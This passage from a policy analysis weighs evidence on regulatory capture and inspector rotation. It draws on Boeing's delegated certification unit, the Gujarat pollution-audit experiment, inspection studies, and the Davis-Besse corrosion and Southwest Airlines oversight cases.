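This finding partly supports both sides. Reorganising the unit reduced the opportunities for retaliation, as defenders of delegation would expect, but those that remain come from Boeing's control over pay and jobs, which critics had warned about. Boeing could reduce these opportunities further by letting the unit's own managers set members' pay and by exempting members from layoffs. But an engineer who hoped for promotion outside the unit would still have a reason to please other managers.

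The panel's finding concerns what Boeing could do, not how often it did it, so we cannot compare it with the 2016 survey results. Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, said that interference was still happening. In a September 2024 update to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing. Earlier that year Congress had also required annual ethics training for unit members. Training may help people recognise improper pressure, but it doesn't make resisting it any less risky.

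### The door-plug blowout

On 5 January 2024, about seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The pilots landed safely, and none of the 177 people on board was seriously injured.

The blowout is hard to blame on company designees, because the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX planes in 2019, so the agency's own staff were giving each new plane its final approval. MPR News (2025) reported that the NTSB blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, and ineffective FAA inspections and audits.

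The accident shows that having government employees issue the final certificate is not enough. By the end of production, a fault may be hidden behind the cabin wall, where neither a Boeing designee nor an FAA inspector would see it. But the accident does not show that designees would have done as well as the FAA, or better, because they weren't issuing these certificates. The expert panel could not settle this question either, because Congress had not asked it to investigate particular accidents.

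A related FAA investigation provides clearer evidence about designees. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of failures to follow quality procedures at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The FAA (2025) also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the plane did not comply with the standards.

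The Act's ban on interference had not ended this kind of pressure, even after more than two and a half years as law. But the member had reached an independent judgement, which is the opposite of identification. The FAA did not say whether the member gave in or whether the other employee was a supervisor. The Act's ban on individual interference applies only to supervisors.

Boeing paid the full fine in January 2026, but this became public only in September, through Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the amount inadequate and easily absorbed as a cost of doing business. It is hard to disagree, since the fine covered hundreds of violations but was about equal to the simulator-training discount Boeing had promised Southwest on three planes. The FAA had set the fine at the legal maximum, so only Congress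 could have made it larger.

These violations are also a reason to be cautious about relying on accident rates. At the hearing on the expert panel, Senator Ted Cruz noted that commercial jets had no fatal accidents in 2023, but the FAA's list of violations begins in September of that year.

### Boeing regains its authority

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. The renewal did not restore Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX or the 787. Boeing had lost that power for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these planes in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, which was a sensible use of their time after the door-plug blowout.

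On 20 July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2026) said that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates. This is better evidence for delegation than a national accident rate, because the planes came from the same factories at about the same time and the main difference was who certified them.

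In its announcement, the FAA did not give the number of planes or faults on each side, or explain how close "comparable" was. If Boeing built 737 MAXs at a rate of 42 a month, each side would have certified at most about 170 in eight months. A serious fault that occurs in one plane in a thousand would have only about a 16% chance of appearing in a group that size. Boeing also knew that the FAA was deciding whether to trust it, which gave it a strong reason to protect its designees from pressure during the trial.

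That pressure may grow as Boeing builds planes faster. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA raised the monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 in 2025, and in May 2026 backed an increase to 47, 24% more than the limit it had imposed after the blowout. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency wanted to be "more collaborative" with Boeing without softening its requirements. The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, on the German news site airliners.de.

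The trial in the factories also tested only the last step of production, but the failures over MCAS happened during design. The FAA has been more cautious about design. When it certified the 737 MAX 7, a shorter version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. These include the areas where it had known too little about the earlier model. The agency did this without closing Boeing's unit, though the whole review took almost a decade.

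## Does time with one host change what inspectors report?

Supporters of short tours expect inspectors to report less as they get used to a host, while supporters of long tours expect them to find more as they learn where to look. The NRC has changed its limit on tour length five times without measuring which happens. Researchers have measured this for inspectors of restaurants, consumer-goods factories and medical-device plants. Those inspectors made only short visits, so the results need care when applied to residents, but they are still better evidence than the opinions and clean records the NRC relied on.

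### Telling leniency from improvement

An inspector might report ten faults at a factory on the first visit and seven on the second. The inspector may have become lenient, the factory may have repaired three faults because of the first report, or the inspector may have decided that three of the original faults were too trivial to report again. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) summarises research on government inspectors that makes the last explanation quite likely. New inspectors tend to cite everything because they can't yet judge which violations are dangerous, while experienced ones use more discretion. An inspector who uses that discretion well reports fewer violations but protects the public just as much.

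| Reason for fewer reported violations | What a new inspector would report | What later accidents or failures would show |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector has become lenient | More violations, some of them serious | More trouble than the reports suggested |
| The host has improved | About as few violations | Less trouble than before |
| The inspector has stopped recording trivia | More violations, nearly all minor | No more trouble than the reports suggested |

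Researchers can learn a lot when a new inspector takes over the same site. If the count jumps back to nine or ten and the factory hasn't changed, the earlier fall was mostly due to the inspector. But if an agency sends someone new because a factory is getting worse, reports of violations will rise whoever goes. Researchers therefore need handovers that are unrelated to the factory, such as those caused by a retirement or a clash of schedules, and they need many of them because some inspectors are stricter than others.

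If a new inspector reports more violations than the last one, the extra violations may be trivial, even when the handover was well timed. To find out whether they are important, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on the inspector's discretion, such as measuring the same chimney again a few days later or counting the products that turn out to be faulty.

### Restaurants, factories and medical devices

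Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After adjusting for how strict each inspector generally was, they found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention in a place they have never seen before.

This result does little to support a time limit. The loss had already appeared by an inspector's second visit to a restaurant, so a limit of five or ten years would not prevent it. Few friendships form after one meeting, which makes fading attention a more natural explanation than loyalty.

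Short and colleagues studied private auditors who check whether factories follow the codes of conduct set by the brands they supply, on matters such as child labour, pay and fire safety. They used records from one of the world's largest companies in this business, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so whether a factory got a familiar auditor had little to do with its condition. This is fairly close to an unplanned change of inspector, though the assignment was not random.

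Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and accounted for the number of earlier audits. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. Other differences between audits had larger effects.

| Difference between audits | Change from the average of 6.5 violations |
|---|---|
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
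| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team has both men and women, instead of only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| It is the factory's third audit, instead of its first | 2.2 fewer |

A factory typically had 2.8 fewer violations at its fourth audit than at its first, whoever did the auditing. Factories had presumably fixed some of their problems, and some may have learned to hide others. This drop is about nine times as large as the effect of a returning auditor, so anyone who compared only early audits with late ones could have blamed the auditors for a change that mostly had other causes.

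A loss of 0.3 violations per audit means about one missing violation in every three audits. Short and colleagues counted a blocked exit the same as a fault with the toilets, so their figures don't show whether returning auditors missed serious dangers or minor faults. A single omission can matter. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met an international standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

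The effect of a returning auditor was about the same size when Short and colleagues looked only at teams of two or more. A colleague's presence therefore doesn't seem to remove the effect, though on some teams every member may have been to the factory before. This finding is mildly discouraging for the NRC, which has long treated a second resident inspector as one of its best protections.

Auditors with more experience of the factory reported fewer violations, but those who had been with the company longer reported more, with each extra year adding less. Auditors with more training in auditing also reported more. An agency that rotates its inspectors loses their knowledge of a particular site, which was GAO's main concern in 1983, but keeps their general skill.

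Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, used 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants over seven years, and 2,863 recalls, to study what happened to a plant's products after the inspector left. Recalls are a useful check because they don't depend on what the inspector chose to write down. FDA investigators resemble NRC residents in one important way, since the government pays them and the plants do not.

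Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. A clean result from an investigator who was new to the plant was a fairly good sign that recalls would be rarer, but it was a weaker sign when the investigator had been there before.

This doesn't show that investigators became more lenient. In an online appendix, Ball and colleagues found no link between an investigator's experience with a plant and the chance of the most serious inspection result, though the estimate is imprecise enough that a moderate change in either direction would fit the data. Still, an agency that watched only for a fall in the most serious results might have noticed nothing wrong. One possible explanation is that returning investigators kept their standards but looked in the same places each time, and so missed faults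 elsewhere.

Alternatively, the FDA may have sent familiar investigators back to troubled plants, which would produce the same pattern even if the investigators were not at fault. Ball and colleagues tested for this and found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor its previous inspection result predicted how well its investigator knew it. Familiar investigators were more common at plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval, but the main analysis adjusted for device type. The link with recalls also remained after they adjusted for differences between individual investigators.

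Recall risk varied with the order of the visits. Of the 1,570 return visits, 1,147 came straight after a visit by the same investigator, and each of these was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher. Where a different investigator had inspected the plant in between, each return visit was associated with a risk about 40% lower. This suggests that an inspector's knowledge of a plant is useful as long as someone else also inspects it. If that knowledge were enough to make inspectors careless, both kinds of return visit should have been associated with higher risk. The 40% figure is surprisingly large, however, and comes from only 423 visits, so some other feature of plants with several investigators may account for part of it.

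In Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), Shah suggested that "overly familiar relationships and unwanted complacency" might explain the extra recalls after repeated visits by the same investigator. Investigators may see a fault and let it go out of friendliness, or they may be too complacent to look for it, and the recall data fit either explanation. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. That projection assumes that repeated visits cause the extra recalls, which is plausible but uncertain because the FDA did not assign its investigators at random.

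### Time compared with payment

Short and colleagues knew which auditors had been to a factory before and who was paying for the audit, so their data allow a direct comparison of the two effects. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer with a returning auditor. But judging by the published estimates, the effect of a returning auditor could be anything from under 1% to about 7%, so the two effects might be nearly equal.

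Auditors also depended fairly little on the factories that paid for these audits. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. When a factory did pay, the money went to a large auditing company, so the auditor who visited may have felt little pressure from it. A Boeing representative depended on Boeing for a salary and a career, so the effect of being on the host's payroll could well be larger than 8%.

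In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had much more power over their auditors. Since 1996 the state has required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the study *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant chose and paid a private firm, which measured pollution on about one day in each of three seasons. The paper reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

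Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false readings were common anyway. Duflo and colleagues explain that a firm had reason to be lenient even towards a plant it would soon leave, because a reputation for leniency would attract the next customer. Rotation does little good when hosts choose the next auditor, because every new auditor has the same reason to please them. The NRC chooses its own residents, so its time limit doesn't have this weakness.

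American companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and reformers have proposed a similar limit there. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. California requires companies that report greenhouse-gas emissions to change verification firms every six years. But changing firms addresses a commercial relationship, whereas Short and colleagues found their effect among individual auditors, who can keep returning to a factory for years if only the firm has to change.

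Duflo and colleagues tested a much broader reform with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Their experiment included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
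| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Independent checks | None that auditors expected | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher fees for the more accurate auditors, in the second year |

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In ordinary audits, their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers'. The reform raised their readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of the gap. The plants also cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. The most polluting plants cut the most, and they had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

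Because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, there is strong evidence that the reform as a whole caused the improvement. There is also good evidence that the auditors' working conditions mattered more than their character. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

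The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, a plant could have bribed the auditor it no longer paid openly. Without random assignment, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, and without a higher fee they could not have afforded to take the measurements. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other reforms. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it helped further, but that comparison was not randomised.

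Random assignment would also have separated many plants from auditors they already knew, so some of the improvement could have come from the change of auditor. This effect was probably small, since an auditor spent only about three days a year at each plant and the old rules already forced auditors to rotate.

The Gujarat experiment supports a more drastic reform at Boeing than the 2020 Act, which let the company propose and pay its unit's members. The experiment did not test a partial reform like that. It also dealt with false readings of measurable pollution, whereas most of the disputes over MCAS involved judgements about risk, which an outside engineer could not have checked with an instrument ten days later.

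### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank examiners resemble nuclear residents more closely than any of these visitors do, because some examiners work at the same bank for years. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had asked him in late spring 2009 to study systemic risk (Beim, 2014). The New York Fed supervised some of the country's largest banks, and some of its supervisors had offices inside them.

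Beim's report soon came to focus on the supervisors. Common Dreams (2014) quotes the report's finding that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture.

According to CU Times (2014), some staff attributed the deference to a lack of seniority and training. Examiners also said it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers seemed not to support them. According to Common Dreams, examiners were also afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Staff did not mainly blame long postings, and if inexperience was the problem, moving people to another bank sooner would not have solved it. The inexperience explanation fits Short and colleagues' finding that auditors with more experience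 and training reported more violations.

Beim collected these views just after a financial disaster, when staff had good reason to look for someone or something to blame. The interviews also can't show whether examiners in their fifth year at a bank behave differently from those in their first. But the report reveals a problem with measuring strictness by counting findings. Managers at the New York Fed watered down findings through several layers of vetting, so fewer could reach a bank even if the examiner inside it was as strict as ever.

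The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also places some of its examiners on site. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 of the largest banks, or about 36 for each. According to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the examiner in charge of each bank had to move to a different bank every five years. The leaders of the smaller teams, which cover particular risks, had to change posts every ten years but could stay at the same bank, for example by examining its lending for ten years and then its asset management for ten more.

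This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is a biased person with the power to make decisions. GAO also noted that rotation can deter a bank from trying to win over an examiner, since the bank gains less from someone who will soon leave. The OCC's rules offer less protection against drifting standards, because a new examiner in charge has to learn what is normal at the bank, and the people best placed to explain it may have been there for 15 years.

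When the OCC assessed its risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how much its staff rotated. Neither would show whether long-serving examiners had become more lenient. The agency also assumed that rotation keeps examiners independent, when it could have used its records to find out.

GAO found that the OCC required its teams to delete drafts of key documents, and did not require them to record the discussions with colleagues and banks that led to important decisions. The drafts could have shown whether an examiner's finding became milder before the final letter to the bank. GAO recommended several layers of review so that one biased examiner could not decide the outcome, but similar layers had weakened findings at the New York Fed. Without the drafts, an outsider can't tell whether reviewers are correcting an examiner's bias or adding their own. Of GAO's nine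 recommendations, the OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has a rule closer to what the medical-device study would suggest. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a 2024 GAO report on the agency. The FDIC did not let the same person lead more than two examinations in a row at a small bank. But it set no such limit for its case managers, who supervise banks over the longer term and could stay with a large bank for years. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotated people in similar jobs every five years.

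### From repeated visits to years of residence

No published study appears to have compared what NRC residents report early and late in their tours, so any estimate for them has to start from inspectors who have a rather different job and spend far less time at each plant. A Gujarat audit firm that kept a plant for the full three years spent about nine days there. A resident spends more time than that at a plant within two weeks, and would spend more than 2,000 working days there during a ten-year tour. Even in the medical-device study, only 114 inspections, or about 2%, were an investigator's fourth or later visit to the same plant.

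The figures can't be extended to a much longer stay, because if the recall risk kept rising by 22% with every consecutive visit, it would be about seven times higher after ten more visits, which is hard to believe. The effect must level off at some point, but nobody knows after how many visits. If it levels off early, a ten-year tour may be no more dangerous than a five-year one, and the NRC was right to keep its experienced people longer, but if it continues for years, the 2025 change was probably a mistake.

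The restaurant result seems the most likely to apply to residents, because anyone's attention can fade in a familiar place. But a resident would get used to a plant within months, long before any tour limit the NRC has ever set, so regular inspections by other people during the tour would help more than ending it earlier. The medical-device study also supports this, since an inspector's return visits looked harmful only when nobody else had inspected the plant in between. On this evidence, the NRC's decision to cut visits by outside specialists in 2026 is more worrying than its decision to lengthen tours.

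The 4% from the factory audits is harder to apply to residents. A resident sees the same people every day and lives near them, so the effect could be several times larger than for an auditor who returns after a year. But a resident also has a supervisor who should be in touch several times a week. The study included no inspectors with that much contact or supervision, so even a rough adjustment would be a guess.

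Gujarat's experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time with one host, but one part of it would work well for nuclear inspections. The NRC could send another inspector, unannounced, to repeat a random sample of a resident's recent checks on the same equipment. Visiting specialists don't provide this comparison because they mostly examine other subjects in more depth. A repeat check would also help with the problem of the worn backup pump, because two inspectors would judge the same wear within days of each other.

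The evidence on familiarity is not a good reason to withdraw resident inspectors. The first residents spent slightly more than twice as large a share of their working time inspecting on site as regional inspectors did. If inspectors find faults in proportion to the time they spend looking, a resident who reported 15% fewer faults than a newcomer would still report about 80% more than a regional inspector. That assumption is crude, but familiarity would have to reduce reporting by far more than any of these studies found to cancel the benefit of the extra time on site.

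The NRC could measure how time at one plant affects its own residents' reports. Many residents leave for a promotion or a better job, not because of the plant's condition. A researcher could compare inspection reports from before and after these handovers to see whether findings rise more when the departing resident had stayed six years than when they had stayed two. Most new residents need a year or more to learn a plant, which would hide some of the difference, so the comparison should cover at least two years after each handover. It would work best on reports from before 2026, when the NRC raised its threshold for recording small faults.

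## Does the failure lie with the inspector or with the agency?

A resident inspector can find a serious fault and report it promptly, but this does little good if senior officials then let the plant keep running. Tour limits, second residents and visiting specialists are meant to improve the information an agency gets from the site. If the failures are mostly in how senior officials respond to that information, replacing the person on site will not protect the public much.

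Four cases from the NRC and the FAA help show where the failures happen. The important questions in each are who knew about the problem, who decided what to do, and whether a new inspector would have changed the result. The cases are not a representative sample, because investigators mostly examine decisions that drew complaints or nearly ended in disaster. Inspectors who have quietly adopted a plant's standards are probably under-represented, since they rarely provoke complaints.

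### Davis-Besse and the photograph of rust

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in northwestern Ohio, found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the reactor's head, the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The head is more than six inches thick and helps hold in the hot, pressurised water that cools the fuel. Corrosion had eaten through it to a thin stainless-steel lining, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. According to GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004), this was the most serious safety issue in the American commercial nuclear industry since the accident at Three Mile Island.

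The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. The water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the head. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. During that time the resident inspectors knew about several signs of a leak, but neither they nor their superiors followed up on them.

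| Sign of a leak | Before the change | Afterwards | Why the NRC did not pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boric acid in the air coolers | The coolers seldom needed cleaning | Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had made cleaning routine |
| Boric acid and rust in the radiation monitors | Filters lasted about a month | The monitors clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | Officials thought FirstEnergy understood the problem and would fix it |
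| Unexplained loss of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, even after a repair in 1999 | The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute |

FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. An inspector who checked the plant's readings against the NRC's rules would therefore have found nothing wrong.

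The most direct warning came during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the head. The resident did not remember the report but had no reason to doubt the official. He told GAO that the photographs would not have alarmed him, because he did not know what the rust and acid might mean. He also assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. The other resident thought he might well have read the report and would have assumed the same. FirstEnergy did not finish the cleaning, although its records indicated that it had.

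The residents may have trusted FirstEnergy because they had grown too comfortable with the plant. They also had some reason to blame a lack of training, since misunderstanding a warning is less embarrassing than ignoring one. But people with weaker ties to the plant made the same mistake. A visiting inspector from the regional office oversaw FirstEnergy's examination of the head in 2000, but his visit did not help. He told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's own notices about boric acid corrosion. Other officials who had overseen the plant said that the head was "not on the radar screen".

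Some people at the NRC knew much more. A 1987 industry study found that boric acid could eat through as much as four inches of steel a year. An internal NRC memo in 1994 recognised that leaking nozzles could corrode a reactor head, but the agency concluded that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. At four inches a year, the acid could get through the head in about 20 months. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002) notes that the agency had test results showing such fast corrosion but few of its staff recognised them. In 1999 the agency had also closed the office responsible for analysing problems at operating reactors and passing on the lessons.

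In this case, long experience of the plant was at least as useful as a fresh look at it. A resident who arrived in 2000 would have found a leak of 0.2 gallons a minute and workers already cleaning the air coolers every month or so. The newcomer might have wondered why the coolers needed so much cleaning, but a resident who had been there since 1997 could remember when leakage was less than half as high. Either inspector would also have needed to know how boric acid corrodes steel.

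The regional office did not make up for what the residents lacked. It had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse for most of the year before June 1998, or from September 1999 to May 2000, so the plant received fewer hours of inspection than normal. It also paid more attention to plants with worse records, because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer. One resident told the office about conditions at Davis-Besse, but it neither sent more inspectors nor told him to look more closely.

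The NRC's reporting rules then made the signs harder to see. From spring 2000, inspectors could include a problem in their reports only if the agency considered it more than minor. According to GAO, earlier reports had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust, but later ones did not. In 2026 the NRC adopted a higher threshold for recording faults, which could hide similar signs, especially where several small faults have one serious cause.

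The task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry could have prevented the corrosion. It found that all three had failed to learn from earlier leaks, and that the NRC had not brought together what it already knew. Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, investigated the 2000 shutdown separately. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) records that the agency's reply acknowledged an "institutional failure". These findings fit the evidence better than the idea that two resident inspectors had sided with FirstEnergy.

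### Seven more weeks of operation

Headquarters, not the residents, decided how long Davis-Besse could keep running. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up in nozzles at a South Carolina plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to combine it with refuelling at the end of March 2002. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down on 16 February and take some precautions in the meantime, and the agency dropped the order.

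The precautions were unimpressive. FirstEnergy would lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, which one NRC official called "window dressing" because it would make so little difference in seven weeks. It would also assign an operator to start the emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke loose. NRC staff thought this would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would have other duties.

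The NRC's own calculation was also a poor argument for waiting. The agency estimated a 1 in 50 chance each year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and about a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core. Multiplied together, these give a yearly risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500, more than five times the added risk at which the NRC would normally refuse to change a plant's licence. Officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks, but the agency put the added risk for that period at 1 in 200,000, ten times the acceptable level in another of its guides. Experts hired by GAO thought the true risk was higher, because the NRC had left corrosion out of the calculation.

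In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's managers told the investigators that they had explained to senior NRC officials what an extra shutdown would cost and warned that the shutdown might affect the region's winter electricity supply. Arora's *Davis-Besse* (2013) includes a copy of the inquiry.

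The NRC's five commissioners rejected the conclusion. In their reply, released with NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), they called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They pointed out that the August request had allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the agency's experts had unanimously agreed that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern. The cracks that FirstEnergy later found were within the range that NRC staff had predicted. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argued that the same cracks proved the staff had been right to want an earlier shutdown.

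The unanimous agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone could agree that an accident was unlikely and still think the plant should close. According to GAO, some of the staff were worried about letting the plant keep running, but none told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough for a nozzle to break loose.

GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim that FirstEnergy's costs influenced the NRC, because the agency had not documented the meetings at which it made the decision. The commissioners admitted that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner. FirstEnergy did bring up its costs with the NRC, and the NRC accepted a higher risk than its guidance normally allowed. These facts are consistent with the claim but do not prove it, because officials might have believed that seven weeks would make little difference.

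The compromise may still have mattered for safety. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the head, in its condition on 16 February, could have lasted another two to 13 months, although it warned that the estimate was very uncertain. At the low end of that range, the head would have failed about two weeks after FirstEnergy's original date of 31 March.

A new resident would not have changed headquarters' view of the nozzles. But if someone had recognised the rust in 2000, headquarters would have had the evidence of a leak at Davis-Besse itself that officials said they lacked when they considered closing the plant. Without that evidence, they could get the proof they wanted only by shutting the reactor down.

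### Southwest Airlines and the supervisor

Aviation's nearest equivalent to the NRC's resident inspectors is the group of FAA inspectors assigned to each large airline. They work for the government, not the airline, but may deal with the same company for years. This arrangement failed at Southwest Airlines in 2007.

After part of an Aloha Airlines 737's fuselage tore off in flight in 1988, the FAA required airlines to check older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered it had missed this inspection on 46 aircraft. The next day it told the FAA supervisor who oversaw its maintenance. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and required FAA inspectors to make sure it did.

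The supervisor instead encouraged Southwest to report the violation through a programme that let airlines avoid penalties if they disclosed their own mistakes. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the aircraft made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

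Two FAA inspectors reported that the supervisor had knowingly let the aircraft fly, and he later admitted it. One of the inspectors had raised concerns about how Southwest complied with safety orders as early as 2003, and in 2006 began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system. The FAA had not reviewed it since 1999 and had left 21 important inspections of the airline undone for at least five years.

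This inspector had therefore been watching Southwest for about four years without becoming lenient, which is evidence that familiarity does not always weaken an inspector. He probably recognised the pattern of violations partly because he had followed the airline for so long. A rule that moved him after three years would have removed one of the few people pressing the FAA to act.

The supervisor's behaviour is the strongest evidence of identification in any of the cases. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the supervisor's office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the supervisor and joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the agency. He ran the airline's compliance with safety orders and its programme for disclosing violations, and represented it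 to the FAA. The supervisor was therefore deciding whether to accept disclosures from a former subordinate.

However, the inspector general's report does not record why the supervisor did it, or how long he had overseen Southwest. He may have wanted to protect people he knew, or he may have believed that punishing an airline for an honest disclosure would discourage others. The FAA had also encouraged its staff to see airlines as customers. In a 2003 initiative, it defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services, which left out most passengers. An inspector could have absorbed that attitude from headquarters without being close to anyone at Southwest.

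Others at the FAA failed too. The manager of the local office did not realise how serious the violation was, because the supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without anyone else reviewing it. By April 2007 an internal review had found that the supervisor was complicit, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. In the meantime, someone made an anonymous complaint against one of the inspectors who had objected. According to the office manager, the supervisor indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. The FAA took the inspector off oversight for five months, although nobody substantiated the complaint. The FAA moved the supervisor to another office and let him keep some of his duties.

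The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors. The FAA replied that repeatedly moving people and their families would be impractical, and estimated what it would cost to move a third of these inspectors each year.

| Who would move every three years | FAA's estimate of the yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors, who lead the oversight of each airline | $12 million |
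| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

The inspector general had not asked for all inspectors to move, so the largest figure was irrelevant. The smallest figure was only slightly more than the fine of over $10 million the FAA proposed for Southwest alone. Moving principal inspectors would have been expensive, but it would have targeted the people who could excuse an airline on their own.

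When the FAA refused, the inspector general suggested that it assess whether inspectors had become too close to their airlines, and reassign those who had. This would be cheaper and would leave inspectors like the two who objected in place. But it would require the FAA to recognise the problem, and at Southwest the agency had responded slowly even after its own review found that the supervisor was complicit. The FAA did agree to have a manager approve each disclosure, and to bar inspectors, for two years after they leave, from representing an airline they had overseen. Together these measures address much of what went wrong without moving any inspectors.

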